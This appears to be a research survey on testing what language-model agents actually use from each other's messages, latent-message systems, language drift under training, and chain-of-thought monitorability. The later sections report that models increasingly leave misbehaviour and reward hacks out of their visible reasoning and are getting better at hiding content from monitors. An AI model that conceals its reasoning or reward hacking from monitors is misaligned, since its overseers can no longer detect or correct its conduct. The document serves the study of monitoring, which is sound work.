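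In the 2WikiMultiHopQA test, they restored much less, replacing only the activations of the last token before the answer, at six layers spread from 15% to 90% of the model's depth. The model computes the first token of its answer from these activations. The deepest replacement overwrites whatever the five shallower ones changed at that token, and only about a tenth of the layers remain to run after it. At that depth, the activations probably contain the choice between the two answers in almost finished form, so copying them restores the receiver's decision more than it explains it.

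The control does not remove this doubt, because activations from another message would carry the answer that message favoured. They would therefore do worse even if they contained only a preference for one answer.

A second experiment restored activations further from the decision. It used Correlated-Trap, a synthetic task in which several agents share a passage that supports a wrong answer and another agent has evidence for the right one. The researchers shuffled the message and restored activations at the tokens between it and the words introducing the answer, but not at those words themselves. This reproduced 16.4% of the answer changes in Gemma-3-4B, 4.9% in Qwen3-8B and 1.3% in Qwen3-4B. The last tokens could still draw on the shuffled message directly, which seems to have outweighed the restored activations. The task and the reference run also differed from the first experiment, so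 position may not be the only reason the scores were lower. Still, these low scores are more informative than the first experiment's high ones, because they suggest that most of the effect does not pass through the tokens in between.

Meng and colleagues also changed Gemma's activations at the last prompt token, one layer at a time. Changing layer 15 restored the largest share of the effect, while changing some other layers reversed it. Activation changes taken from a different question also worked best at layer 15. The researchers had paired questions that shared a template and a correct label, so some of what they restored may have been a push towards that label. They say finding a smaller set of activations that preserves the effect is still an open problem.

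Activations can be useful without explaining anything. The same researchers trained a small scoring function to decide which of two senders' messages a receiver should use. When Qwen3-8B answered 2WikiMultiHopQA questions in its own words, its accuracy was 56.7% with a selector that used only the messages' text and 61.5% with one that also used the senders' and receiver's activations. Gemma's accuracy was 38.3% and 42.9%, respectively. The method requires the receiver to read every combination of messages, which means four for two messages and 1,024 for ten.

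### Messages with no text to read

A researcher studying latent messages has to work with internal numbers from the start. Some systems send the sender's hidden states, the activations from its last layer. Others send its key-value cache, the numbers a model stores at each layer so that it can use earlier tokens when processing later ones. If a program places the sender's cache in front of the receiver's own, the receiver continues as though it had processed the sender's context itself.

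Du, Wang and colleagues, in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, argue that reducing rich internal states to tokens limits what agents can tell each other. *Beyond tokens* puts the capacity of text at about 15 bits per token and the capacity of latent messages three to four orders of magnitude higher. For example, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold about 65,000 bits. Ramesh and Li, in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, report that exchanging activations improved performance by up to 27% over natural language with less than a quarter of the computation.

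Capacity is only an upper limit on what a receiver might use. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* reports that, in a four-agent system, simple classifiers could recover the task and each agent's role from the hidden states almost perfectly. This is positive signaling, but as in the matrix games, it does not show whether any receiver acts on the information.

### Splitting the effect of a latent message

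Zhang and Emu adapted the older measures to test this. They studied LatentMAS, a system that Zou, Yang and colleagues, in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed to pass latent messages without any extra training. Zhang and Emu kept the receiver's prompt and settings fixed and gave it one of four inputs:

- no message
- the current-example message, which the sender produced for the problem at hand
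- an other-example message, which the sender produced for a different problem in the same test set, with about the same length
- a self-generated message, which the receiver produced for the problem at hand with the same amount of computation

They then defined five measures:

| Measure | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Positive signaling | The message and whether the sender's own answer was right |
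| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the current-example message and with none |
| CIC | The receiver's predictions with the current-example and other-example messages |
| Content-attributable gain | The receiver's accuracy with the current-example and other-example messages |
| Self-substitution gap | The receiver's accuracy with the current-example and self-generated messages |

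The first three measures take their names from the older research but are calculated differently. Here, CIC uses a symmetric variant of KL divergence to compare predictions under two messages, and it does not average over every message the sender might send. Its values therefore cannot be compared with those from the matrix games.

The accuracy figures are linked by a simple identity:

(current − none) = (other − none) + (current − other)

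The left side is the overall effect of communication. The first term on the right is the effect of an other-example message, which is about the wrong problem, and the second is the content-attributable gain. The identity holds whether or not the two parts work separately inside the receiver, because the accuracy with the other-example message cancels out. The table gives the results in percentage points for grade-school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH-500) and science questions (ARC-Challenge).

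| Benchmark and model | Overall effect | Effect of an other-example message | Gain from this example's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

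On GSM8K, a message about a different problem lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.17 points, and switching to the right message recovered 5.17 of them, so communication seemed to make almost no difference overall. On MATH-500, communication raised the same model's accuracy by 15 points, but a message about a different problem was enough to raise it by 8.33. A developer who compared only accuracy with and without the channel would have missed the opposing effects on GSM8K and attributed the whole gain on MATH-500 to the sender's ideas.

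Content-attributable gain compares the receiver's performance with the right message to its performance with a wrong one. A wrong message may mislead the receiver, so the gain can be positive even when communication doesn't help. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B would have done slightly better with no message.

Zhang and Emu also found that shifts in the receiver's probabilities for the first token of its response were a poor guide to accuracy. Large shifts did not imply a better score, and on MATH-500, accuracy rose even in runs where these probabilities hardly changed. These models reason at length before they answer, so a message may well take effect only later in the response.

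### Could the receiver have written it?

Comparing the other agent's message with a self-generated one separates the benefit of a second agent from the benefit of additional computation. If the receiver does equally well with its own latent message, the second agent has contributed only computation.

On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's self-substitution gap was −2.00 points, so its own message helped slightly more than the sender's, although the confidence interval included zero. The content of the sender's message mattered, but the receiver could probably have produced it alone. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern on MATH-500. With the sender's message, it scored only 1.88 points higher than with a message about another problem, but 10 points higher than with its own message (95% interval 2.5 to 20).

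The second result is strange when combined with the identity. Communication raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 10 points overall, so a gap of 10 points means that the self-generated message improved accuracy no more than sending no message. A message about somebody else's problem apparently raised accuracy by 8 points. This could be a real property of the system, but the experiment ran each of its 40 problems only once, so 10 points is a net difference of four answers.

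All of the samples were small, with 40 to 100 problems per model and benchmark and one to three random seeds. The content-attributable gain for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 had an interval from 0.42 to 12.5 points. Zhang and Emu decided in advance to treat effects within 1 point of zero as negligible, but on the two maths benchmarks, none of the intervals for content or the self-substitution gap was narrow enough to fall within that range. The data can therefore support a few claims that an effect exists, but they can't show that any effect is absent.

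### Receivers that need the information

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested LatentMAS on a larger scale, with 500 problems per condition and up to five seeds. They also varied whether the receiver could solve the task without the sender. In one task, the sender saw four invented facts, each pairing two nonsense words, such as "invyqqz" and "zevrlel". The receiver saw one of the words and had to choose its partner from four options. Without the sender's information, it could only guess. The table compares this task with two ordinary benchmarks, all using Qwen3-8B.

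| Cache given to the receiver | Invented facts | MedQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 100% | 75.2% | 93.7% |
| One from another example | 11% | 74.8% | 93.7% |
| All numbers set to zero | 2% | 60.5% | 93.0% |

The cache clearly conveyed the invented facts to the receiver. When the receiver got a cache from another example, it answered from the wrong facts, so its accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, and about 64% of its answers matched the correct option for the other example. On the ordinary benchmarks, using another example's cache made almost no difference to accuracy. Cheng and colleagues established that the difference was within 2.8 points for all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark. They chose that margin because it was the average gain that Zou and colleagues had reported for LatentMAS over text. With a second model family, Mistral, they found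 no advantage for the right cache but could not establish that the right and wrong caches were equivalent.

The only clear advantage among the seven was 1.52 points, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Zhang and Emu had estimated an advantage of 5.17 points for the same model and benchmark, using different problems. The larger experiment suggests that the real effect is small.

The choice of replacement greatly affected the MedQA results. Using a cache from a different medical question lowered the receiver's accuracy by only 0.4 points, while setting the cache to zero lowered it by 14.7. A researcher who tried only zeroing might have concluded that the sender's medical reasoning was valuable. Zeroing may itself impair the receiver, since it pushed accuracy on the invented facts far below guessing. Yet on ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B got 95.8% right with a zeroed cache and 88.3% with the correct one. Zeroing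 is therefore not a neutral replacement for a latent message, just as filler labelled with the partner's name is not a neutral replacement for a text message.

*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports a similar pattern from a simpler test. LatentMAS did about as well or better on maths and science when the researchers removed the transfer between agents. On code generation, agents did better with latent messages than a single agent did, but text messages helped considerably more.

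A channel may fail to deliver information that the receiver needs. Cheng and colleagues tested two other systems on the invented-facts task. KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache, reached 32% accuracy, compared with 23% when the cache came from a different example. C2C, which converts one model's cache for use by a different model, scored 23% whether the cache came from the same example or a different one. In both systems, the receiver almost always answered correctly when its prompt included the facts as text.

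### Swapped messages in other systems

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues ran similar tests on diffusion language models in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026). These models start from a blank or partly blank text and revise it repeatedly, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained an adapter that compresses the sender's state into four lists of 128 numbers and feeds them to the receiver. In one experiment, two agents each saw one of the two facts needed to answer an eight-option science question. The receiver answered 72.6% of questions correctly without a message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a message from another question.

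Zhang and Emu's identity splits the overall effect of 8.2 points into −25.8 points from receiving a wrong message and +34.0 points from content specific to the question. The 34.0 points are good evidence that content matters, but they are about four times the 8.2-point benefit of having the channel.

The content may also be simpler than a scientific fact. Training encouraged the message to preserve the correct answer's label, so the sender could have been passing on its own guess. Because the swapped messages came from questions with different labels, each would then have pushed the receiver towards a specific wrong option.

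A lookup task gives better evidence of what the numbers meant. One agent knew which of ten slots it needed, and the other had the table of codes but did not know which slot to look up, so they had to exchange a request and a reply. Accuracy was 9.8% without messages and 100% with them. When Gazzaev and colleagues changed the relevant entry in the second agent's table, the first agent gave the new code every time. This showed that the message carried the code, and the researchers did not have to translate any of its numbers to establish it. The channel depended on supervised training for each task, and reusing it on other tasks brought no detectable benefit.

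In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers replace one model in a latent-message system. They started with small models and a channel based on the method of Du and colleagues. A Qwen receiver solved 12% of maths problems with its original partner, 0.67% after a different model replaced that partner, and 0.5% with no message. Like the codes that agents invent in referential games, the trained channel worked only for its original pair.

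LatBridge avoids this by connecting every agent to a shared model, the Bridge. The receiver gets only a general instruction and the latent message, so the message is its only source of information about the specific problem. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the message states with those from another problem of the same type, the accuracy of Qwen receivers fell from 22.7% to 0.4% on maths and from 30.4% to 7.5% on choosing the next action in a simulated household. The accuracy of Llama receivers fell from 10.0% to 0.8% on maths and from 21.8% to 6.5% on the household task.

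These large drops do not show that the receiver used the sender's reasoning. LatBridge has a faster mode that builds the message directly from the task prompt, without the sender. With the larger models, this mode averaged 50.5% on maths and 44.8% on household actions, compared with 28.7% and 28.0% when the sender took part. The receivers needed the problem description, and the sender's contribution seems to have lowered their scores. A swapped-message test cannot show whether a receiver relies on the problem description or the sender's reasoning, because it replaces both.

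### Does text lose anything important?

In *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, Wenzel (2026) set out to show that models encode information that text cannot fully express. He used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When one agent passed information to another as text, 88% of the features disappeared and others replaced them. A classifier identified the concept under discussion with 99.4% accuracy from the sparse latent messages and 80.4% from text.

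Despite this, latent messages only matched text on tasks that involved concepts in several languages, and never did better. Adding latent features to a text message did not help either. Wenzel concluded that most of the lost features described the surface form of the text and were irrelevant to the task.

This weakens the argument by Du and colleagues that having to turn internal states into tokens holds agents back. The conversion loses much of the information, but the receiver did not need it on these tasks. Wenzel notes that harder tasks might give a different result, and Ramesh and Li reported gains over text. Latent messages probably save computation in some cases, but there is still only weak evidence that they let agents share ideas that text cannot express.

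### Questions that need internal access

Replacing the text is still the simpler way to find out which part of a text message matters. Meng and colleagues used this method themselves on Correlated-Trap, and it required no access to the receiver's internals. Gemma got 89.7% of questions right with the sender's whole message, 90.1% with only its facts and reasoning, and 52.2% with only its suggested answer.

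Replacing a message's text cannot separate the routes by which the message affects the receiving model. Suppose a reviewer's comment comes before the patch in the fixer's context, and the fixer rewrites arithmetic that the comment did not mention. The fixer may have drawn on the comment directly while writing the new code, or the comment may have changed how it processed the patch. Deleting the comment removes both influences. With internal access, a researcher could delete the comment and restore only the activations at the patch's tokens to their original values. If this brought back the rewrite, the comment's influence on how the fixer processed the patch would be enough to cause it.

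With latent messages, researchers need internal access to run any test, and they cannot paraphrase the message or reverse its conclusion by hand. They can still create a meaningful counterfactual by editing what the sender reads, as Gazzaev and colleagues did with the table of codes. This shows that a fact reached the receiver, but not where in the message it lies. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not explain what individual message positions mean, and that wrong answers alone may not reveal whether the sender, the channel or the receiver was at fault.

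All of these experiments used open-weight models with no more than about 15 billion parameters. Companies that sell access to larger models usually provide text and perhaps some token probabilities, but no activations. An outside researcher studying a team of agents built on such models therefore has to rely on replacing the agents' messages.

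## Language drift caused by training

The tests so far examine agents at one point in time. If designers keep training a team for reward, its messages can change, and an analyst who relies on an earlier interpretation may misread them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an early case of this language drift, in which Lee, Cho and Kiela trained agents to communicate in human language and then rewarded them only for task success. The messages stayed useful to the agents but moved away from ordinary usage unless the researchers added constraints on grammar and meaning.

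*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguished structural, semantic and pragmatic drift and proposed a measure for each. The networks it studied were very small by present standards, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The distinctions are still useful because a message can pass a check for one kind of drift while showing another.

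### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues used a referential game with cartoon scenes of two characters, Mike and Jenny. In each round, both players see a target picture and one distractor. People had written about six captions for each picture, so the researchers could train senders on ordinary English. But each caption describes one picture on its own, so a sender still has to learn which details set the target apart. Rewarding correct picks teaches this but can also cause drift.

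Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. One sender that learned to write captions and then trained on reward alone described a picture as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. The measure of structural drift is the log probability of the message under a general language model. The lower it is, the less the message resembles ordinary English.

Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. For example, one sender wrote "the tent is in the tree" because it sometimes used "tree" for the ground. Researchers measure this drift using the log probability of the message given the target picture, under a model trained to caption pictures. They can also count how many words the message shares with human captions of the picture, if those exist.

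Pragmatic drift is a difference between how the sender's partner interprets a message and how a person would. One sender wrote "Mike has a hat" when this was true of both pictures. A human receiver could only guess, but the agent that had trained with the sender picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture, but did not establish what. As a rough measure of pragmatic drift, they subtract the success rate of human receivers from that of the co-trained receiver.

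The sender in the hat example could only choose among captions that people had written for the target, so all its messages were fluent and true. The choice of caption can still carry a private signal. A choice among five captions can convey up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and the receiver needs only 1 bit to tell two pictures apart.

### Success with partners and with people

The researchers trained senders in several ways, each with a receiver that learned alongside it, and then collected 400 human judgements per sender. The table gives the success rates on pairs of similar pictures.

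| How the sender learned | Co-trained receiver | Human receivers | Fluency (log probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Reward only | 98% | 50% | not measured |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% | −442.0 |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Captions and reward together, low weight on captions | 94% | 71% | −18.1 |
| Captions and reward together, equal weight | 90% | 69% | −10.7 |
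| Reward for choosing among captions (first version) | 92% | 81% | −10.2 |
| Reward for choosing among captions (second version) | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

A sender trained only on reward developed a code using 100 symbols. Its partner decoded the messages almost perfectly, but people did no better than chance at interpreting them.

The sender that learned captions first did better with people, who understood it 62% of the time, but training it to communicate had lowered that rate from 78%. The KL penalty, which discourages a sender from moving its word probabilities away from those it had before this training, restored most of the lost fluency but raised human success only to 69%.

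People did best with senders whose English could not change during training. In the last two rows, a frozen captioning model proposed 20 captions, and the sender learned from reward only which one to send. The sender in the last row chose by predicting how a receiver would respond to each caption.

Part of the problem was that the receiver learned at the same time as the sender. Lazaridou and colleagues also built a fixed receiver, trained in advance on human captions, whose success with a sender predicted human success well. When they retrained four of the senders using rewards from this receiver, human success rose from 69% to 75% for the sender with the KL penalty and from 81% to 86% for the first caption chooser. It hardly changed for the second caption chooser and fell from 71% to 68% for the remaining sender. A fixed receiver can therefore help, but it does not guarantee readable messages.

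The difference between the two receivers is an imperfect measure of pragmatic drift, because it also depends on how capable each receiver is. With the second caption chooser, people did better than the co-trained receiver, probably because they are better at matching sentences to pictures. There could therefore be some drift even when the difference is zero.

### Why a fluency score misses drift

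The two senders that learned from both captions and reward differed greatly in fluency, at −18.1 and −10.7, but people understood them about equally well. The sender that wrongly described a tent as being in a tree scored −10.2 for fluency, almost the same as the sender people understood best. The fluency score doesn't detect this kind of error, because "The tent is in the tree" is a good English sentence and is wrong only about the picture.

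These two senders scored almost the same, −8.8 and −8.6, even on the measure that takes the picture into account. The first misused words only occasionally, which has little effect on an average. Both also chose from captions to which the frozen captioning model already assigned high probability, so they were bound to score well.

Neither score reliably detects pragmatic drift. Lazaridou and colleagues showed this with senders that chose among human captions of the right picture. When training on reward changed only the choice of caption, the co-trained receiver succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When it also changed the networks that both agents used to process the pictures, the co-trained receiver's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

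Most of this change came from the receiver's improvement. If the sample was again 400 judgements per sender, the four-point fall for people is close to what chance could produce. The safer conclusion is that the receiver learned to get more out of ordinary captions and that people gained nothing from the change.

### Drift in reasoning text

More recent work on drift concerns the chains of thought of reasoning models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an extreme example from an evaluation of GPT-5, whose reasoning included the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." It also gives a milder example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge. A fixer would probably understand the second message, but a person new to the project might not.

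Strange text can still be useful to the model that wrote it. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of reasoning traces considerably harmed performance.

Their own paper is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when a program can confirm that its final answer is right. They define the language drift of a model π as

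LD(π) = E[D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

Here x is a prompt, P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write in response, D is the KL divergence, and E is the average over prompts. Nobody can compute P for real text, so the definition is a tool for proofs. Sullivan and Koller use it to prove three theorems:

1. RLVR sets no upper limit on drift. The reward ignores the reasoning text, so a model's reasoning can become arbitrarily unlike human writing without any loss of reward.
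2. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example solutions, does set a finite limit, because the model must keep giving those examples a reasonable probability.
3. Whatever cap a developer puts on drift, some looser cap allows a higher reward.

The proofs treat a training run as any sequence of models in which the reward never falls (or, for supervised fine-tuning, the fit to the examples never gets worse). They therefore show what each kind of training permits, which may differ from what a real training algorithm does. The limit for supervised fine-tuning could also be enormous, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a supervised run may drift further than an RLVR run in practice. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They hypothesise that drift appears mainly when a task is new to the model, so that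 it has to discover new behaviour.

### Certainty counts as drift

Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift also grows when a model only becomes surer of its answers. The third theorem therefore does not show that making reasoning easier to monitor must harm performance, although they take it to suggest this.

Suppose people respond to a maths problem with one of two solutions, both in plain English. They write the right one 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. A model learns to write exactly the same two solutions, and training makes it choose the right one more often:

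| Model's probability of writing the right solution | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 bits |
| 99% | 0.21 bits |
| 99.99% | 0.86 bits |
| 100% | infinite |

The wording never changes and a person could read every solution, but drift becomes infinite because the model no longer writes something that people sometimes write. The proof of the third theorem uses the same fact. A model that always gives the best answer has infinite drift, even if its reasoning is ordinary. If the definition measured the divergence in the other direction, from the model's distribution to the human one, the perfectly accurate model would score only 0.15 bits.

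Sullivan and Koller recognise that the change can be entirely in the answers, but they still count it as language drift. Their example is a problem that people nearly always get wrong. If a model wrote the usual human reasoning and then gave the right answer, it would be attaching right answers to wrong arguments, so the arguments would no longer mean what they used to. This is true, but the model could instead write a correct argument that people rarely think of, in language they understand. A new proof, for example, may be very unlike anything people have written and still be readable.

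Experiments must therefore determine whether keeping language readable reduces reward. DeepSeek's developers found that penalising their R1 model for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance. Lazaridou and colleagues' results are mixed. The unrestricted code had the highest success rate with its partner, at 98%. But the first caption chooser, which could not alter its English, reached 92%, while the sender that learned captions and could then change them reached 82%, perhaps because choosing among 20 sensible captions is easier to learn than choosing every word.

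*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. High mutual information between reasoning and output would not by itself make the reasoning readable, since a private code can also be informative. In further tests on models whose reasoning had not deteriorated, monitors became more successful at predicting unsafe responses, which is stronger evidence of readability. These gains show that developers can train for monitorability, but not how doing so affects performance.

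### Guessing the answer from partial reasoning

Sullivan and Koller tested their hypothesis on the maths problems of GSM8K. They started from small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen that had been trained only to predict text. They trained each model with RLVR and, separately, on worked solutions, using five random seeds for each method, for a total of 30 runs.

The researchers could not compute drift itself, so they measured legibility, or how well an outside reader can predict from a text what its writer will go on to conclude. They cut each reasoning trace at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through, and gave the fragments to three other small models. Without seeing the question, these models had to guess the final answer of the model that wrote the trace. A guess counted as correct if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong.

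For example, the start of one trace shows that Sarah spends $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens, so a reader can already guess that the answer will be 16.

The table compares the two kinds of training. Negative legibility figures mean that RLVR produced the less legible traces. The figures are areas between two curves, not percentages, so they indicate direction and relative size.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
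|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to outside models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility to other runs of the same kind | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

Traces from Llama and Gemma became less legible under RLVR, while Qwen's did not. The pattern held across versions with similar accuracy, so differences in accuracy do not explain it.

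Qwen was also the only model that could do the task before training. Its first answer was right on 41% of the problems, but it then went on to write further questions of its own, which lowered its score. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. This fits the idea that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour, but the comparison covers only three models, and Qwen was also the largest and most capable.

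The examples of drift are mild. In one problem, John gets a 30% discount on dog grooming that normally costs $100. The supervised Llama model subtracts $30 from $100 and gives the cost as $70. The RLVR version calls the $100 "the cost of the dog", subtracts the discount, and then reports $70 as the cost of the grooming. In another trace, it writes that 2 fewer jewels than 25 is "2 - 25 = 23". The answers are right and a person can follow the reasoning, but "the cost of the dog" now refers to the price of grooming, much as the reference of "tree" changed for the earlier sender.

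A lower score in this test can have causes other than a change in the language. If the first half of a trace only restates the problem, a reader will guess the answer later, however plain the wording. The supervised models also learned to imitate GSM8K's solutions, and the readers may well have seen similar solutions in training. In that case, part of the difference in scores comes from the readers' familiarity with such solutions.

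The last row of the table is more relevant to agents that must understand each other, because the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. Separate RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma read each other's traces less well than separate supervised runs did, which suggests that each RLVR run came to write traces in its own way. However, supervised runs have an advantage because they all copy the same solutions. The readers also differ between the two conditions, so a less capable set of readers could alone lower the score. Matching the runs for accuracy reduces this problem, and the differences for Llama and Gemma remained after matching, at −0.15 and −0.14. A cleaner test would compare how well a run reads its own traces with how well it reads those of another run.

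To check whether the models used their reasoning, Sullivan and Koller also replaced each trace with one of similar length from another problem. The probability of the original answer fell in every run, which is some evidence that the traces influenced the answers. This is a listener-effect test in which the model is the receiver of its own text.

Private reasoning only has to make sense to a model with the same weights as the one that wrote it, whereas a message has to make sense to another agent. If that agent's weights are frozen, the sender probably gets more reward by keeping to language the receiver already understands. If both agents train together, they can settle on an interpretation that nobody else shares, as one pair did with Mike's hat. Results on reasoning text therefore cannot show whether messages would drift more or less than reasoning does.

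### Evidence from frontier models

The models in these 30 runs had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the evidence from much larger models concerns reasoning that is missing from the text, not words that have changed their meaning.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that a trace can be coherent from one sentence to the next and still skip a step that only a stronger model could fill in. A weak reader would fail to follow such a trace even if every word kept its usual meaning.

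In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening. Some were weakening faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any working, solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for models the institute had tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

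OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies the same two abilities. Models that predicted text better before any further training could do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect both trends to make models harder to monitor. OpenAI's documentation for Astra already reports a decline in monitorability. According to a passage quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

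Google has measured more directly how training changes the text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the company's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run that trained on the model's visible reasoning. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its reward hacks (cases where it earned reward by exploiting a flaw in the task) at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant.

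The model in Google's run left information out, but it may have kept using every word in its ordinary sense. A fluency score would not have detected the omission, and checking the remaining claims might not have either. Agents could also start leaving information out of their messages if developers graded a team's transcripts and rewarded the agents for how good the transcripts looked.

Training can also affect text that nobody grades. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that rewarding a model for attractive final answers may change its reasoning, because largely the same weights produce both. Shared layers similarly linked messages to actions in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games. However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can improve monitorability as a by-product.

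### Teams that train together

No one seems to have published a measurement of language drift in a team of language models that train together, though researchers have studied how to keep such training stable. *TeamTR* (2026) fine-tunes the agents in a team one after another. The agents take turns writing to a shared context, so an update to one agent changes what all the others read. Data collected before the update then no longer represents the situations the next agent will face.

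*TeamTR* deals with this by limiting how far each update can move an agent's behaviour. In its analysis, the team-performance penalty for reusing old data grows with the square of the number of agents, so it is about four times as large for a team of six as for a team of three. The penalty does not measure whether people can read the agents' messages.

A limit on each update compares an agent only with its previous version, so small changes can still accumulate in one direction. If every update made a reviewer one percentage point more likely to write "safe to merge" about a failing patch, each change would look minor, but after 50 updates the phrase would mean very little. To limit the total drift, developers would have to compare the agent with a fixed reference, as Lazaridou and colleagues did with their KL penalty.

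*Xeno-Interpretability* argues that drift is most likely when communication is limited or penalized, or when the agents' messages and task performance are optimized together for the same reward. Agents then benefit from sending only the information their partners need. For example, in a coding team penalized for every token, the reviewer might shorten "the date parser fails on leap years, so add a check" to "parser, leap", and later to a phrase that only the agent fixing the code understands. The older experiments make this prediction reasonable, but it appears not to have been tested on agents already fluent in English, which have less need to invent their own language.

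### Measuring drift in a team

A researcher could test for language drift in the code-review pipeline by saving copies of the reviewer and fixer throughout training and running each pair on the same held-out patches. All of Lazaridou and colleagues' measures can be adapted for this test, but each needs a suitable reference.

For structural drift, the reference should be review comments by human developers. A general language model might assign a low log probability to "nit: rebase, then LGTM" (a minor request, followed by "looks good to me"), even though such comments are common among developers. The log probability should also be divided by the number of tokens, since long comments otherwise score worse than short ones. The agents' messages from before training are easier to collect, but comparing against them shows only that the language has changed, not that it has moved away from human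 usage.

To check for semantic drift, the researcher can use the patch and its test results in place of the picture, and see whether "tests pass" is true as often as it was before training. Yang and colleagues' detector, which compares an agent's claims with the record of its work, could do this on a larger scale. False claims might increase only because the reviewer had become less careful, even if the words had kept their meaning. It would be a stronger sign of semantic drift if the phrase had become a reliable signal of something else, such as a short patch.

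Measuring pragmatic drift requires a reader who has not trained with the team, such as a human developer or a frozen model, and who gets the same patch and context as the fixer. The fixer and this outside reader may differ in skill, so the researcher should look at how the gap between them changes during training. Suppose that, before training, the fixer repairs 70% of the patches and the outside reader repairs 72%. After training, the figures are 90% and 74%, so the fixer has gone from 2 points behind to 16 points ahead. The fixer may also have become a better programmer, so the researcher should also measure both readers' success without comments and compare how much the comments help each of them.

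The test has to measure whether the outside reader repairs the patch correctly, because language models respond to almost any text in their prompts. The reader also needs the full transcript, because usages that the agents settled on within one conversation could otherwise look like drift from training.

Lazaridou and colleagues' fixed receiver predicted human success well, which suggests that a frozen model could do most of the reading while people check a sample. Sullivan and Koller used readers from three model families because any one family may itself have drifted from human usage. Using readers from a single family would be a poor choice for the code-review test too, particularly if the team was built on that family.

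KL divergence from the starting model is also practical, since researchers with access to the models can compute it from token probabilities. To keep certainty from counting as drift, they can split it into two parts:

D(verdict and wording) = D(verdict) + average D(wording, given the verdict)

The average weights each verdict by how often the starting model gives it. Suppose a reviewer approved half of all patches before training and approves 90% afterwards, but still uses the same words for each verdict. The wording term is zero, so the total divergence of 0.74 bits comes entirely from the verdicts. The split works best if the reviewer records its verdict in a separate field, so that nobody has to infer it from wording that may have drifted. It cannot detect pragmatic drift in which only the fixer's interpretation has changed, because the reviewer's messages would look the same.

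A researcher can also train several teams separately and swap their members, much as Sullivan and Koller had models from separate runs read each other's reasoning. If a reviewer works well with its own fixer but badly with an equally capable fixer from another team, the first pair has probably developed a private convention. If the swap makes no difference, the teams may still have drifted in the same direction, especially if they started from the same model and earned the same rewards. The agents could then understand each other across teams while a human reader could not understand them.

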